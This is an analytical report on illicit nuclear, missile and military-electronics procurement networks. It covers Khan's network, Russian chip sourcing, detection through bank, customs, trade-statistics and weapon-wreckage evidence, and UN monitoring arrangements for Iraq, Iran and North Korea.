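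In *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, Arnold (2017) studies resilience, meaning how networks change and adapt under risk and uncertainty, which a map of a network at one moment cannot show. He asks which internal and external drivers protect a network and which make it vulnerable. Internal drivers could include spare suppliers and trust between relatives, while external drivers could include a protective government or a new export law. Arnold criticises governments for reacting to new methods when they could anticipate them. His framework treats controls and networks as adapting to each other, so a measure that works this year may fail once buyers have adjusted.

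The Khan case fits the theory well if his selling is treated separately from Pakistan's buying. The sales depended on his designs, his contacts and his standing in Pakistan, and they collapsed when he and his main partners could no longer operate. Fitzpatrick reported in 2007 that few of the 40 or so people publicly linked to Khan were in prison. Investigators were confident that none of them was still in the business, but were less sure about unidentified associates. According to Carnegie (2010), Albright thought a network this wide was hard to organise and therefore rare.

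Pakistan's procurement was state-backed and did not stop. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes a European intelligence report that found that Pakistan was seeking more material after early 2004 than it needed for spare parts. According to Dawn, Fitzpatrick told journalists in 2007 that the country still relied to some extent on illicit sources.

The workshops at the edge of Khan's network could be replaced even while it was running. Tahir first planned to make the aluminium components in Turkey, then moved the work to Malaysia. Rotors were harder to make because they need maraging steel and great precision, and SCOPE could not produce them. None had reached Libya when the programme ended, a year after the simpler parts began to arrive. A seizure of rotors would probably have set Libya back much further than the loss of 2,208 casings.

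Sanctions on Li's companies were not enough, since he could keep trading through other companies. His case does not show what happens when a broker disappears, because nobody has removed him. Iran also has other brokers. According to FDD's *Iran Purchases Missile Fuel Materials From China* (2025), The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that an Iranian company had recently ordered ammonium perchlorate, a fuel ingredient, from a Hong Kong firm, enough for an estimated 800 missiles. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the contract. Iran Watch (2026) describes another group, the MVM partnership, which has coordinated purchases of propellant ingredients for an Iranian chemical company. These suppliers deal in different materials from Li's graphite, so they did not necessarily take over his business. But Iran Watch finds that most of the propellant ingredients come from China,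 which makes China's export policy a more promising target than any single broker, although only Beijing can change it.

Russia's network is the hardest of the three to break by removing people, because trading in standard chips takes no rare skill and a new company in Hong Kong can take over within weeks from one that Washington has listed. Russia's weakness is its dependence on particular chips. Engineers design a missile's circuit board around them, and substituting another can mean redesigning and retesting the board. Some of these chips have only one manufacturer, but it may have sold them to distributors all over the world, so officials have to find out which of the distributors' customers are buying for Russia.

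## Detecting a procurement network

A procurement network tries to pass for ordinary trade, so it has to ask for prices, apply for licences, register companies, pay through banks and declare goods to customs. Each step leaves a record, but different organisations hold the records, and few can tell from their own files that anything is wrong.

### Enquiries and refusals

The earliest record of a procurement attempt is often an email asking a manufacturer for a quotation. It arrives before any goods move and can reveal what a weapons programme lacks. RUSI's *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia's Silicon Lifeline?* explains why some companies are much better placed than others to notice an odd request. A firm that makes specialised nuclear or defence equipment may complete only a few sales a year, mostly to customers it knows. The largest electronics distributors sell hundreds of thousands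 of products to a changing set of buyers, so an order for 500 ordinary chips does not stand out. Even a specialised firm may delete a strange email without telling anyone. Officials who visit a company after its goods turn up in a weapon often search its order book for further attempts. Few reports of suspicious requests become public, so it is hard to judge how many networks they have exposed.

Governments also learn from each other's refusals. If Germany refuses a licence for a milling machine, the buyer may try Italy. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, Italian officials must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, they must consult it, and explain their decision if they approve the sale anyway. Members of the supplier regimes exchange similar notices of refusals. But officials may not recognise a buyer who returns under a new name, and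 the records don't cover sales for which nobody sought a licence. Governments keep the notices confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether one led to a particular discovery.

### Bank reports

Banks see who paid whom, which can help link front companies paid by the same source. US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert listing 22 red flags for Russian evasion of export controls. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* notes that no single red flag is conclusive. The alert also warned of attempts to buy simple consumer goods that are not on the control list, so banks cannot rely on the list to identify which payments to examine.

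In November 2023, BIS and FinCEN extended the scheme to evasion anywhere in the world and gave banks a key term to include in their reports so that investigators can find the relevant ones. FinCEN says BIS uses the reports to investigate violations. Arnold & Porter's *BIS and FinCEN Joint Alert* (2023) lists red flags that include a company with almost no web presence and a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay the seller) that consigns the goods to the bank instead of the end user. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026), another FinCEN alert in May 2026 covered networks that support Iran's Revolutionary Guards, including their use of front companies and digital assets.

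Payments helped expose Li Fangwei, but banks know much less about the goods, since a payment instruction may say only "electronic parts". Some buyers also avoid banks. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) cites leaked emails about deals between Russia's drone factory at Alabuga and Sahara Thunder, a front company run by Iran's defence ministry. The deals covered drone components and metals, and were paid for partly in gold.

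### Company registers, contracts and intelligence

Company registers list owners, directors, addresses and founding dates. They helped researchers trace Li Fangwei's companies and New Matrix's owners. They are less useful when someone set up a company to hide its owner. Hayes points out that a Hong Kong company needs no physical office there and that its ultimate owner can live anywhere. Registers can also make unrelated companies look connected, because thousands of them may use the same agent's office as their registered address.

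ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) describes trade that sanctions-list screening misses. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, found that unsanctioned merchants in Hong Kong and mainland China had helped hundreds of Western-made devices reach the battlefield.

Public tenders and contract awards can show who a company's actual customers are. JSC Morion, a Russian firm, makes oscillators, the parts that keep time in electronic circuits. Before 2022 it won 395 contracts to supply Russia's missile, rocket and aerospace industry, according to Hayes, and investigators later found its oscillators in the Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles. The United States did not sanction Morion until October 2024, and the EU followed in February 2025. Contract records usually list the main supplier but not the foreign firms it buys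 from, and a government can classify the records.

Intelligence agencies can learn things that aren't in these records, such as what a network plans to ship next month. A tip from inside Khan's network apparently led them to the BBC China. But agencies may withhold what they know from licensing officials or a court to protect their sources.

### Customs records and mirror statistics

Customs declarations cover far more trade than any of the other sources. They list a product code, a value and a destination, and in some countries commercial firms sell shipment records that name the buyer and seller. Hayes reports from such records that KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after February 2022, while its trade with a company in China rose sharply. RUSI's *The Orlan Complex*, a joint investigation with Reuters and the Russian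 news outlet iStories, found that firms close to the maker of the Orlan-10 drone had drastically increased their imports of critical Western components since the invasion.

But a seller may falsify a declaration by listing a sanctioned item under the code for a similar permitted one, or by naming a country where the goods will never arrive. Mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, can expose a false destination. If Germany records $10 million of engine parts leaving for Kyrgyzstan, Kyrgyzstan should record about $10 million arriving.

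The two figures rarely match exactly, for innocent reasons:

- Exporting countries usually record the value of the goods alone, while importing countries add insurance and freight. Goods worth $100 on departure might enter the books at $107 on arrival.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and fall into the next year's figures.
- Customs officers tend to watch imports more carefully, because they collect tax on them.
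- The two customs services may choose different codes for the same product, and some countries' data have large gaps.

Most of these causes are fairly stable from year to year, and the first and third should make recorded imports higher than exports. Analysts therefore look for a sudden fall in the ratio of imports to exports.

### Goods that disappeared on the way to Central Asia

Such a fall occurred in 2022. *The Eurasian Roundabout*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025), studies exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three are in a customs union with Russia, and lorries from Europe can reach them by crossing Russia.

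An earlier version of the study, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), gives figures for individual products. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports worth between 89% and 110% of what the EU and Britain said they had exported there in 2017–21. In 2022 the ratio was 30%. For a category of engine parts it fell from 95% in 2021 to 17%. The share of the expected imports that went missing is therefore:

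- Vehicle parts: between 1 − 30/89 and 1 − 30/110, or 66% to 73%
- Engine parts: 1 − 17/95, or 82%

Across all products, more than $2 billion of trade with the three countries was unaccounted for in each of 2022 and 2023. The most likely explanation is that lorries unloaded the goods in Russia.

The economists tested this by comparing the three countries with other importers, and sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones, before and after the sanctions. The ratio was stable from 2017 to 2021, then fell for all types of goods, but by an extra 18% for sanctioned dual-use goods and about 30% for sanctioned industrial goods. Unsanctioned goods disappeared too, perhaps because many Western firms had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia. EU trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union, showed no similar change. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia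 in February 2023, losses of those goods declined relative to losses of other goods. Together these results make an innocent explanation for the total hard to defend, though they cannot prove that any particular consignment was diverted.

Mirror statistics reveal only part of the evasion. According to Chupilkin and colleagues, the missing goods made up about half of the additional exports to the three countries. The other half arrived, so both sides' records agree, and buyers could then send the goods on to Russia. The method also cannot detect smuggled goods that nobody declared, or separate controlled goods from uncontrolled ones with the same customs code.

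The route replaced little of what Russia lost, even with both halves counted. The table gives the inflation-adjusted changes in exports for March to December of 2022 and 2023, compared with the average for the same months of 2017–21.

| Exporter | To Russia | To the three countries |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | −$65.2 billion | +$5.3 billion |
| China | +$20.4 billion | +$11.4 billion |
| Turkey | +$4.3 billion | +$1.4 billion |

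The extra $5.3 billion through the three countries is about 8% of the $65.2 billion fall in direct sales. For more than 450 product lines, however, the increase was over half of the fall. China's larger contribution leaves no gap in the mirror statistics because China openly records its exports to Russia.

The study also tested whether bank checks affect this trade. It divided products by how often traders pay for them with letters of credit, which require checks by a bank at each end. Among products where letters of credit are common, EU exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about 21% more than exports of other goods. Among products where they are not common, sanctioned exports rose about 55% more. Stricter checks probably explain much of the difference between the two groups, although the products may also differ in other ways.

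Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* found the same surge in International Monetary Fund data and concluded that it was too large for local demand to explain, though it describes the evidence as circumstantial. The route seems to have stayed open, since a Washington think tank found that flows of priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose significantly in 2025, according to the Odessa Journal.

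### Parts recovered from weapons

Trade data can show that chips probably reached Russia, but not what happened to them there. Researchers who find chips in a crashed missile know where they ended up, but have to trace how they got there.

In *Silicon Lifeline*, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, radios and jamming equipment. They built a database from technical assessments of weapons captured or used in Ukraine since February 2022. They also inspected a sample of the weapons and compared the parts with manufacturers' published descriptions and serial numbers. They found at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of them apparently from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). The Chartered Institute of Export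 & International Trade's *Western parts found in Russian weapons* reports that only about 80 were subject to export controls. Companies could therefore normally sell most of these types of component without a licence.

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, traces individual parts. Its investigators photograph a weapon where they find it, record every marking, and ask the manufacturer who bought the part. In July 2023 it identified an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two types of component in drones that Russia had used. The company was not on any UN, EU or US sanctions list at the time.

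According to Hayes, the organisation documented well over 12,000 components and sent more than 1,500 trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Many of the supply chains it traced led back to the same few large distributors, even for parts from different manufacturers. This is probably its most useful finding for enforcement, since officials can watch a few distributors more easily than hundreds of manufacturers.

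The investigators also compared the dates on parts. In a Kh-69 cruise missile assembled in the spring of 2024, Russian companies had made 29% of the components dated 2021 but 90% of those dated 2023. Russia had apparently replaced many foreign parts in that missile, but it had not done so in its Shahed-type attack drones. The investigators could identify the makers of more than 1,400 components from 20 of these drones, and all but 15 of those components were foreign.

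More recent findings also vary. *What is Oreshnik Made Of?*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO, found mostly Russian and Belarusian chips in the remains of the Oreshnik, one of Russia's newest ballistic missiles. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* reports that 78% of the microelectronics in the older Iskander's navigation system are of US origin.

By August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to ArmyInform's *Foreign technology is killing Ukrainians* (2026). They include an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI, from a new cruise missile. The total is about 13 times RUSI's 2022 count, but this does not show that Russia's dependence on foreign components has grown, because the Ukrainians examined over seven times as many systems and may have counted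 differently.

All these figures depend on what investigators recover. An explosion destroys some parts and makes others unreadable, and investigators learn nothing from a missile that lands in the sea. Wreckage also does not contain the foreign machine tools used to make the weapon.

### What a serial number can prove

In July 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president said the country had given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered parts, and told them, "Investigate and stop this" (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026).

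A serial number identifies a single unit, so a manufacturer that kept good records can say when it made the unit and who bought it. The date alone can be valuable, because a chip made in 2021 may have reached Russia legally before the sanctions, but one made in 2025 cannot have. The adviser said that parts made in 2025 in the United States, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, Switzerland and China were still reaching Russia. Dates can also show how fast a network moves parts. A Shahed that fell in April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made that January.

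Investigators cannot tell from the number who diverted the part. IO+'s *European tech supply chain loopholes are powering Russian drones* (2026) describes an Austrian motion sensor made in 2024, shipped to a company in Hong Kong that July and later recovered from a Russian drone. The Hong Kong company may have known where the sensor was going, or it may have sold it to another trader who knew. Only the company's sales records, or those of the next buyer, could show which happened, and European investigators may have no way to obtain them.

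Tracing components repeatedly can narrow down who may have diverted them. Conflict Armament Research found two types of component from one European manufacturer in the navigation systems of three North Korean missiles. The manufacturer had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers were three Chinese wholesalers. One of the wholesalers had bought components of the kinds found on separate occasions in March and September 2024. Another had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009. Both facts justify a closer look at the wholesalers, but neither shows who sent the parts to North Korea.

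Many cheap components have no serial number. They may carry a batch code shared with thousands of others, so a trace leads to a list of possible buyers. Others are counterfeit, and their numbers may lead to an innocent customer. RUSI's *The Orlan Complex* says conclusive proof is difficult for this reason, and its researchers assumed that most of the parts they examined were genuine.

Tracing can still change what a company does. The Ukrainian adviser said that one Dutch company's components had disappeared from Shaheds after work with manufacturers and law enforcement, but he did not say what replaced them.

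### The common high priority list

Recovered parts also helped governments decide which goods to watch. The G7 countries and the EU publish a common high priority list of items that Russia's weapons industry particularly wants. The February 2024 version contains 50 customs codes in four tiers. The first tier covers integrated circuits that Russia cannot make itself and that few companies produce, and the fourth includes machine tools and equipment for making electronics. Customs codes are already on the shipping papers, so a customs officer or bank clerk can use them even if they cannot check the technical parameters in a control list.

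Conflict Armament Research compared the list with the parts it had found in a Kh-69, a North Korean missile and several Shahed-type drones. Fewer than 10% of those parts were missing from the list. This overlap is partly to be expected, because the list concentrates on goods that investigators regularly find in weapons.

The list also helps analysts pick out importers. In *Russian Company Elmak Procures "High Priority" Items for Russia's War Efforts*, Albright and Faragasso studied a Moscow-linked trade in Western electronics worth over $5 million, almost all of it through China. More than 90% of the items the Russian trading company Elmak imported were in the list's first tier. But an ordinary electronics factory buys goods under the same codes, so a high share of first-tier items matters most when the importer is in Russia or sells there.

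### Automated analysis and the lack of ground truth

Trade, ownership and payment records are too numerous for people to read, so they are well suited to machine learning. In graph analysis, a common method, software first matches records that refer to the same company under different spellings, then links companies that share owners, addresses, telephone numbers or customers. It can then give a higher risk score to a new company with several links to known offenders. C4ADS, an American non-profit, and WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese businesses, have used trade and ownership records to look for diverted AI chips.

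Holland & Knight (2026) describe an operation in which FinCEN looked for money laundering along the border with Mexico. The agency analysed more than a million reports of large cash transactions and about 87,000 reports of suspicious activity. It said that such processing turns scattered information into "reliable, decision-grade leads", but the number of records the software processed doesn't show how often its leads are right.

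Measuring a detection model's accuracy requires cases in which the correct answer is known. For procurement networks, the only such cases are the networks that investigators have caught. A model trained on these learns to recognise similar networks, so testing it on other caught networks will probably overstate its accuracy. Companies without a known offence are a poor comparison group because some of them are guilty.

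Suppose a model flags 100 companies out of 10,100, and investigators confirm that 30 of them diverted goods. They know that 30% of the flags were correct, but not how many offenders the model missed among the other 10,000 companies. To estimate that number, they would have to investigate a random sample of the unflagged companies. If they examined 200 and found one offender, their best estimate would be 50 missed offenders, but the true number could plausibly be from one to about 275. Few agencies would spend months investigating 200 apparently innocent companies to get such an imprecise estimate.

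Parts recovered from weapons provide the firmest test of a model, because a chip found in a missile indisputably reached a military user. Analysts could withhold the results of completed traces from the model and check whether it identifies the distributors those traces led to. This would measure how well the model finds suppliers of missile and drone electronics, but analysts would learn little about its ability to find buyers of machine tools or centrifuge parts, which rarely turn up in wreckage.

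## International monitoring of Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Investigators who trace missile parts or compare trade statistics usually work outside the buyer's country, and depend on companies and governments that may not answer them. The UN Security Council can remove some of these limits by requiring every state to report or refuse sales to a particular buyer, and requiring the buyer to admit inspectors. It has tried to oversee dual-use purchases by Iraq, Iran and North Korea, each in a different way.

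| Arrangement | Legal basis | Main information | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's import notifications | Resolution 1051 (1996) | Notices from Iraq and from exporting states, plus inspections | Inspectors left in 1998, and again in 2003 |
| Iran's Procurement Channel | Resolution 2231 (2015) | Proposals from exporting states | UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| Panel of Experts on North Korea | Resolution 1874 (2009) | Governments, companies, seized goods | Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024 |

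### Iraq's purchases before and after the Gulf War

After the Gulf War of 1991, Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, inspected the rest. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, copy documents and question officials, though Iraq often obstructed them. In September 1991 one team found records of the nuclear weapons programme in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the records. The inspectors learned from such records and from supplier governments that Iraq had bought centrifuge designs, parts and machine tools in Europe, many of them from German firms and engineers.

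Sellers sometimes told UNSCOM more than Iraq did. They disclosed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraq said its hospitals needed it to diagnose infections. Growth medium is an ordinary product, and only the quantity pointed to a weapons programme. The hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them nearly two centuries, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological warfare agents.

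The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1051 on 27 March 1996, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The resolution set up a permanent system for monitoring Iraq's dual-use imports. Iraq had to notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA before importing listed items, and all other states had to send the unit notices of intended sales, with data from the exporters. The unit could compare the two notices for each sale, and inspectors could then examine the item in Iraq. The method resembles mirror statistics, but it applies to single items and starts before delivery.

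Because smugglers would not file notices, states also had to report any attempt they heard of to get around the mechanism. In November 1995, a few months before the vote, Jordan had seized 115 gyroscopes bound for Iraq, which came from dismantled Russian missiles. One delegate told the UN Security Council that the system would eventually benefit Iraq too, by encouraging foreign companies to trade with the country.

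The system lost most of its value in December 1998, when the inspectors left shortly before American and British bombing. Officials in New York kept reviewing contracts, but nobody could check the goods in Iraq. Inspectors from UNSCOM's successor and the IAEA returned in November 2002 and learned that Iraq had illegally imported about 380 missile engines while they were away. They left again in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

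### The aluminium tubes

While the inspectors were out of Iraq, US intelligence agencies had to assess one large purchase from a distance. In early 2001 they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium alloy tubes through Hong Kong. Jordan stopped a shipment that summer, which allowed analysts to examine the tubes directly.

The purchase of the aluminium tubes broke the sanctions regardless of their purpose, which the agencies disagreed about. The tubes were 81 millimetres in diameter, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers tubes made of aluminium this strong if they are wider than 75 millimetres.

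The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges. It inferred from the size of the order that Iraq planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories, who know centrifuges best, thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for rockets in Iraq's declared programme of short-range artillery rockets.

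| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alloy | Rotors need it | Iraq had used the same alloy for rockets in the 1980s |
| 81 millimetres wide, about a metre long | Too narrow and thick-walled without extensive changes | An exact fit for Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket |
| 60,000 tubes | Enough for a very large plant | Plausible for a rocket that armies fire in salvos |
| Other purchases | Iraq would also need vast numbers of other parts | Iraq would need no centrifuge parts |

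The alloy and the number of tubes fit both rockets and centrifuges, so they gave little reason to favour either explanation. The dimensions and the lack of other purchases favoured rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* describes the lack of purchases as one of the Energy Department's main points, because a centrifuge plant on that scale would have needed hundreds of thousands of other very specific components, and nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy them. This was not conclusive, since intelligence agencies miss shipments, as they did with Libya, but in this case they would have had to miss a great many.

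The agencies misjudged the price of the tubes, which should have helped to settle the matter. The official estimate, with CIA support, treated a premium price as a sign that Iraq valued the tubes highly. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* notes that the Energy Department had asked an American manufacturer to quote a price for the same tubes, and the quote was higher than the price Iraq had negotiated.

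The October 2002 estimate said that most agencies saw the tubes, and Saddam Hussein's personal interest in them, as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme, according to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department had the best technical critics of the tube evidence. Its analysts rejected the centrifuge explanation, but its intelligence office still accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, as the Wilson Center's archive notes in presenting the US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002).

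Once IAEA inspectors were back in Iraq, they could test the rocket explanation on site. They visited the rocket factory, read drawings and purchase records, and asked the engineers why they had specified such precise tubes. The Washington Post (2003) reported in January that the new tubes bore an inscription including the word "rocket". On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets.

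The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) that the evidence found after the war did not support the nuclear explanation for the tubes. It supported the Energy and State departments' view that they were probably for rockets.

The CIA focused on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. Almost anything on a nuclear dual-use list would pass that test, because governments list items for that reason. The better question was which use explained all the evidence, including the purchases Iraq had not made.

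### How the IAEA analyses nuclear trade

In most countries the IAEA has far less access than it had in Iraq. It checks that nuclear material stays where a state has declared it, and it uses trade information to look for activities the state has not declared.

The International Atomic Energy Agency relies partly on information that companies volunteer. After A. Q. Khan's network came to light, the agency set up a team to analyse nuclear trade and asked governments to put it in touch with their companies, which can pass on suspicious enquiries. The agency hears only from companies that choose to report and whose governments cooperate.

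The IAEA also receives information under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives it wider access. A state with a protocol reports its exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, including the quantity, date and intended location. If the IAEA asks, an importing state with a protocol must confirm what it received. But the list of specified equipment covers only items made specially for nuclear use, so it leaves out general-purpose frequency changers. The agency therefore depends on information provided voluntarily about such purchases, which a procurement network would find easiest to disguise.

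Analysts first work out which nuclear process an item could serve, then whether the state has declared any such process, and finally whether the quantity makes sense. In 2004, for example, the IAEA learned that an Iranian contractor had asked a European middleman about buying 4,000 magnets suited to the P2 centrifuge. Iran had described its P2 work as small-scale research, which would have needed far fewer. Iran said the contractor had mentioned large orders only to interest the supplier. Such a mismatch gives the agency grounds to ask questions and request a visit, but it does not prove that a secret plant exists, because much of the equipment is also used in other industries.

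Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021 and later removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. According to the UN Security Council's *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024), the IAEA then "lost continuity of knowledge" of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran was making. Other states could still report what they exported to Iran, but the IAEA could no longer compare those reports with complete information about Iran's workshops.

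### The Procurement Channel for Iran

From 2006 the Security Council banned many nuclear and missile-related sales to Iran. The nuclear deal of 2015 replaced much of the ban with a licensing system called the Procurement Channel. Resolution 2231 gave it legal force, so every state needed the Council's approval before allowing a listed nuclear or dual-use export to Iran, even one for a car factory. The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) sets out the steps:

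1. The exporter applies to its own government, which sends a proposal to the Security Council. The proposal describes the item and names the exporter, the importer, the end use and the address where the item will be used. An Iranian authority signs a certificate confirming the use.
2. The Council passes the proposal to a working group of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States, with an EU representative. The group has 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, and can recommend approval only by consensus.
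3. If the group recommends refusal, two members can take the case to the Joint Commission, the body that supervised the whole deal. They have five working days to do so, and the commission has ten to decide.
4. The Security Council makes the final decision within five working days.

The exporting state also had to secure a right to check the item's use and location after delivery. The group shared proposals for nuclear uses with the IAEA. Rules adopted by the Joint Commission (2016) allowed the IAEA to attend part of the group's meetings as an observer.

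By December 2022 the Council had received 52 proposals from five countries, according to the UN Security Council's *Fourteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2022). It had approved 37 and refused five, and exporting states had withdrawn ten. Cases took an average of 50 calendar days. An uncontested proposal that used the full extension would take 35 working days, or about 49 calendar days, so the group was roughly keeping to its timetable.

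Few exporters used the channel, although speed was not the main problem. Many officials had expected a large number of requests, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counted 16 by mid-June 2017, about a year and a half after the channel opened. The total reached 37 in June 2018, and only 15 more arrived in the following four and a half years. In May 2025 the working group had no proposals to review, although it had met 99 times, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

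The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* cites financing as one obstacle to using the channel. International banks were reluctant to handle any business with Iran, and dual-use goods were riskier than most. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and its procurement working group, and began to restore its own sanctions. European companies could then face American penalties even for sales the Security Council had approved.

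Low use of the channel is hard to interpret. Iran may have needed few listed goods, given up on Western suppliers, or bought what it wanted without seeking approval. UN reports from late 2018 also covered suspicious activity outside the channel, according to the Washington Institute. The channel still had some value for enforcement while it lasted, because if customs officers found a listed item on its way to Iran without a letter of approval, they could treat it as a violation without having to prove what it was for.

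### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Under the deal's "snapback" procedure, if a party complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. France, Germany and Britain triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

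This ended the Procurement Channel. Most Council members hold that the earlier bans are back in force. Russia and China say that the three European states had no right to act and that all UN restrictions lapsed on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On either view, exporters can no longer apply to the channel.

Snapback also formally restored the Council's sanctions committee for Iran and its panel of experts, but neither has been able to work normally. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) states that Russia and China opposed updates to the sanctions list in April 2026 and rejected the candidates for the panel. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, with 11 Council members voting in favour and two abstaining. The Council had never approved a member of the panel, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US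 proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), an Associated Press report.

IAEA inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency's last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the agency's board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Britain told the General Assembly in October that the sanctions still bound every state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), but no UN experts now report on who breaks them, which makes Iran's purchases harder to follow.

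### The Panel of Experts on North Korea

North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in April 2009 and has not let them back. The Security Council created a Panel of Experts that June to help its sanctions committee. The panel grew to eight specialists in fields such as missiles, shipping and finance, and reported twice a year. Its members could not investigate inside North Korea. They wrote to governments and companies, inspected seized cargo, studied satellite images and ship movements, and examined wreckage, including parts of a rocket that South Korea recovered from the sea after a launch in December 2012.

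One of the best-known cases of the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea began in April 2012, when North Korea paraded new missiles on very large off-road vehicles. The panel traced the vehicles to a Chinese manufacturer. China said the company had sold six of them for hauling timber, and gave the panel the end-user certificate in which the North Korean buyer had promised to use them for that purpose. In 2013 the panel concluded that North Korea had most likely converted them into missile launchers. China's cooperation let the panel identify the seller and the false declaration, but the panel learned of the diversion only because North Korea displayed the vehicles.

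The panel could also embarrass members of the Council that had created it. Its last report, in March 2024, ran to about 600 pages and confirmed several Russian violations, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026). It also noted that Russia had stopped publishing trade data in April 2022, which made its trade with North Korea much harder to measure. Later that month Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired on 30 April. Russia wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves. The United States and its allies thought Russia used the veto to hide its arms purchases from North Korea. The panel's recent findings make this explanation plausible, though Russia may have had both reasons.

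The sanctions are still in force. In June 2026, a South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk reported that North Korea's banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The end of the UN monitoring panel may have contributed to the rebound, but so may Russia's closer relations with North Korea, which would have weakened enforcement even if the panel had continued.

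### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven countries, among them the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. It has published three reports:

- In May 2025 it covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.
- In October 2025 it covered hacking and North Korean IT workers abroad. It found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September and used cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.
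- In September 2026 it covered North Korean labourers abroad, who earned the government up to $800 million in 2025.

None of these reports is mainly about dual-use goods, though the money they describe can pay for such goods. The team draws on its members' intelligence and on public sources. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) notes that the October 2025 report also used information from private companies. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) explains that the team notified 35 countries before publication and printed replies that contained substantial new information. This gives governments a chance to correct mistakes, which matters because outsiders cannot check the intelligence.

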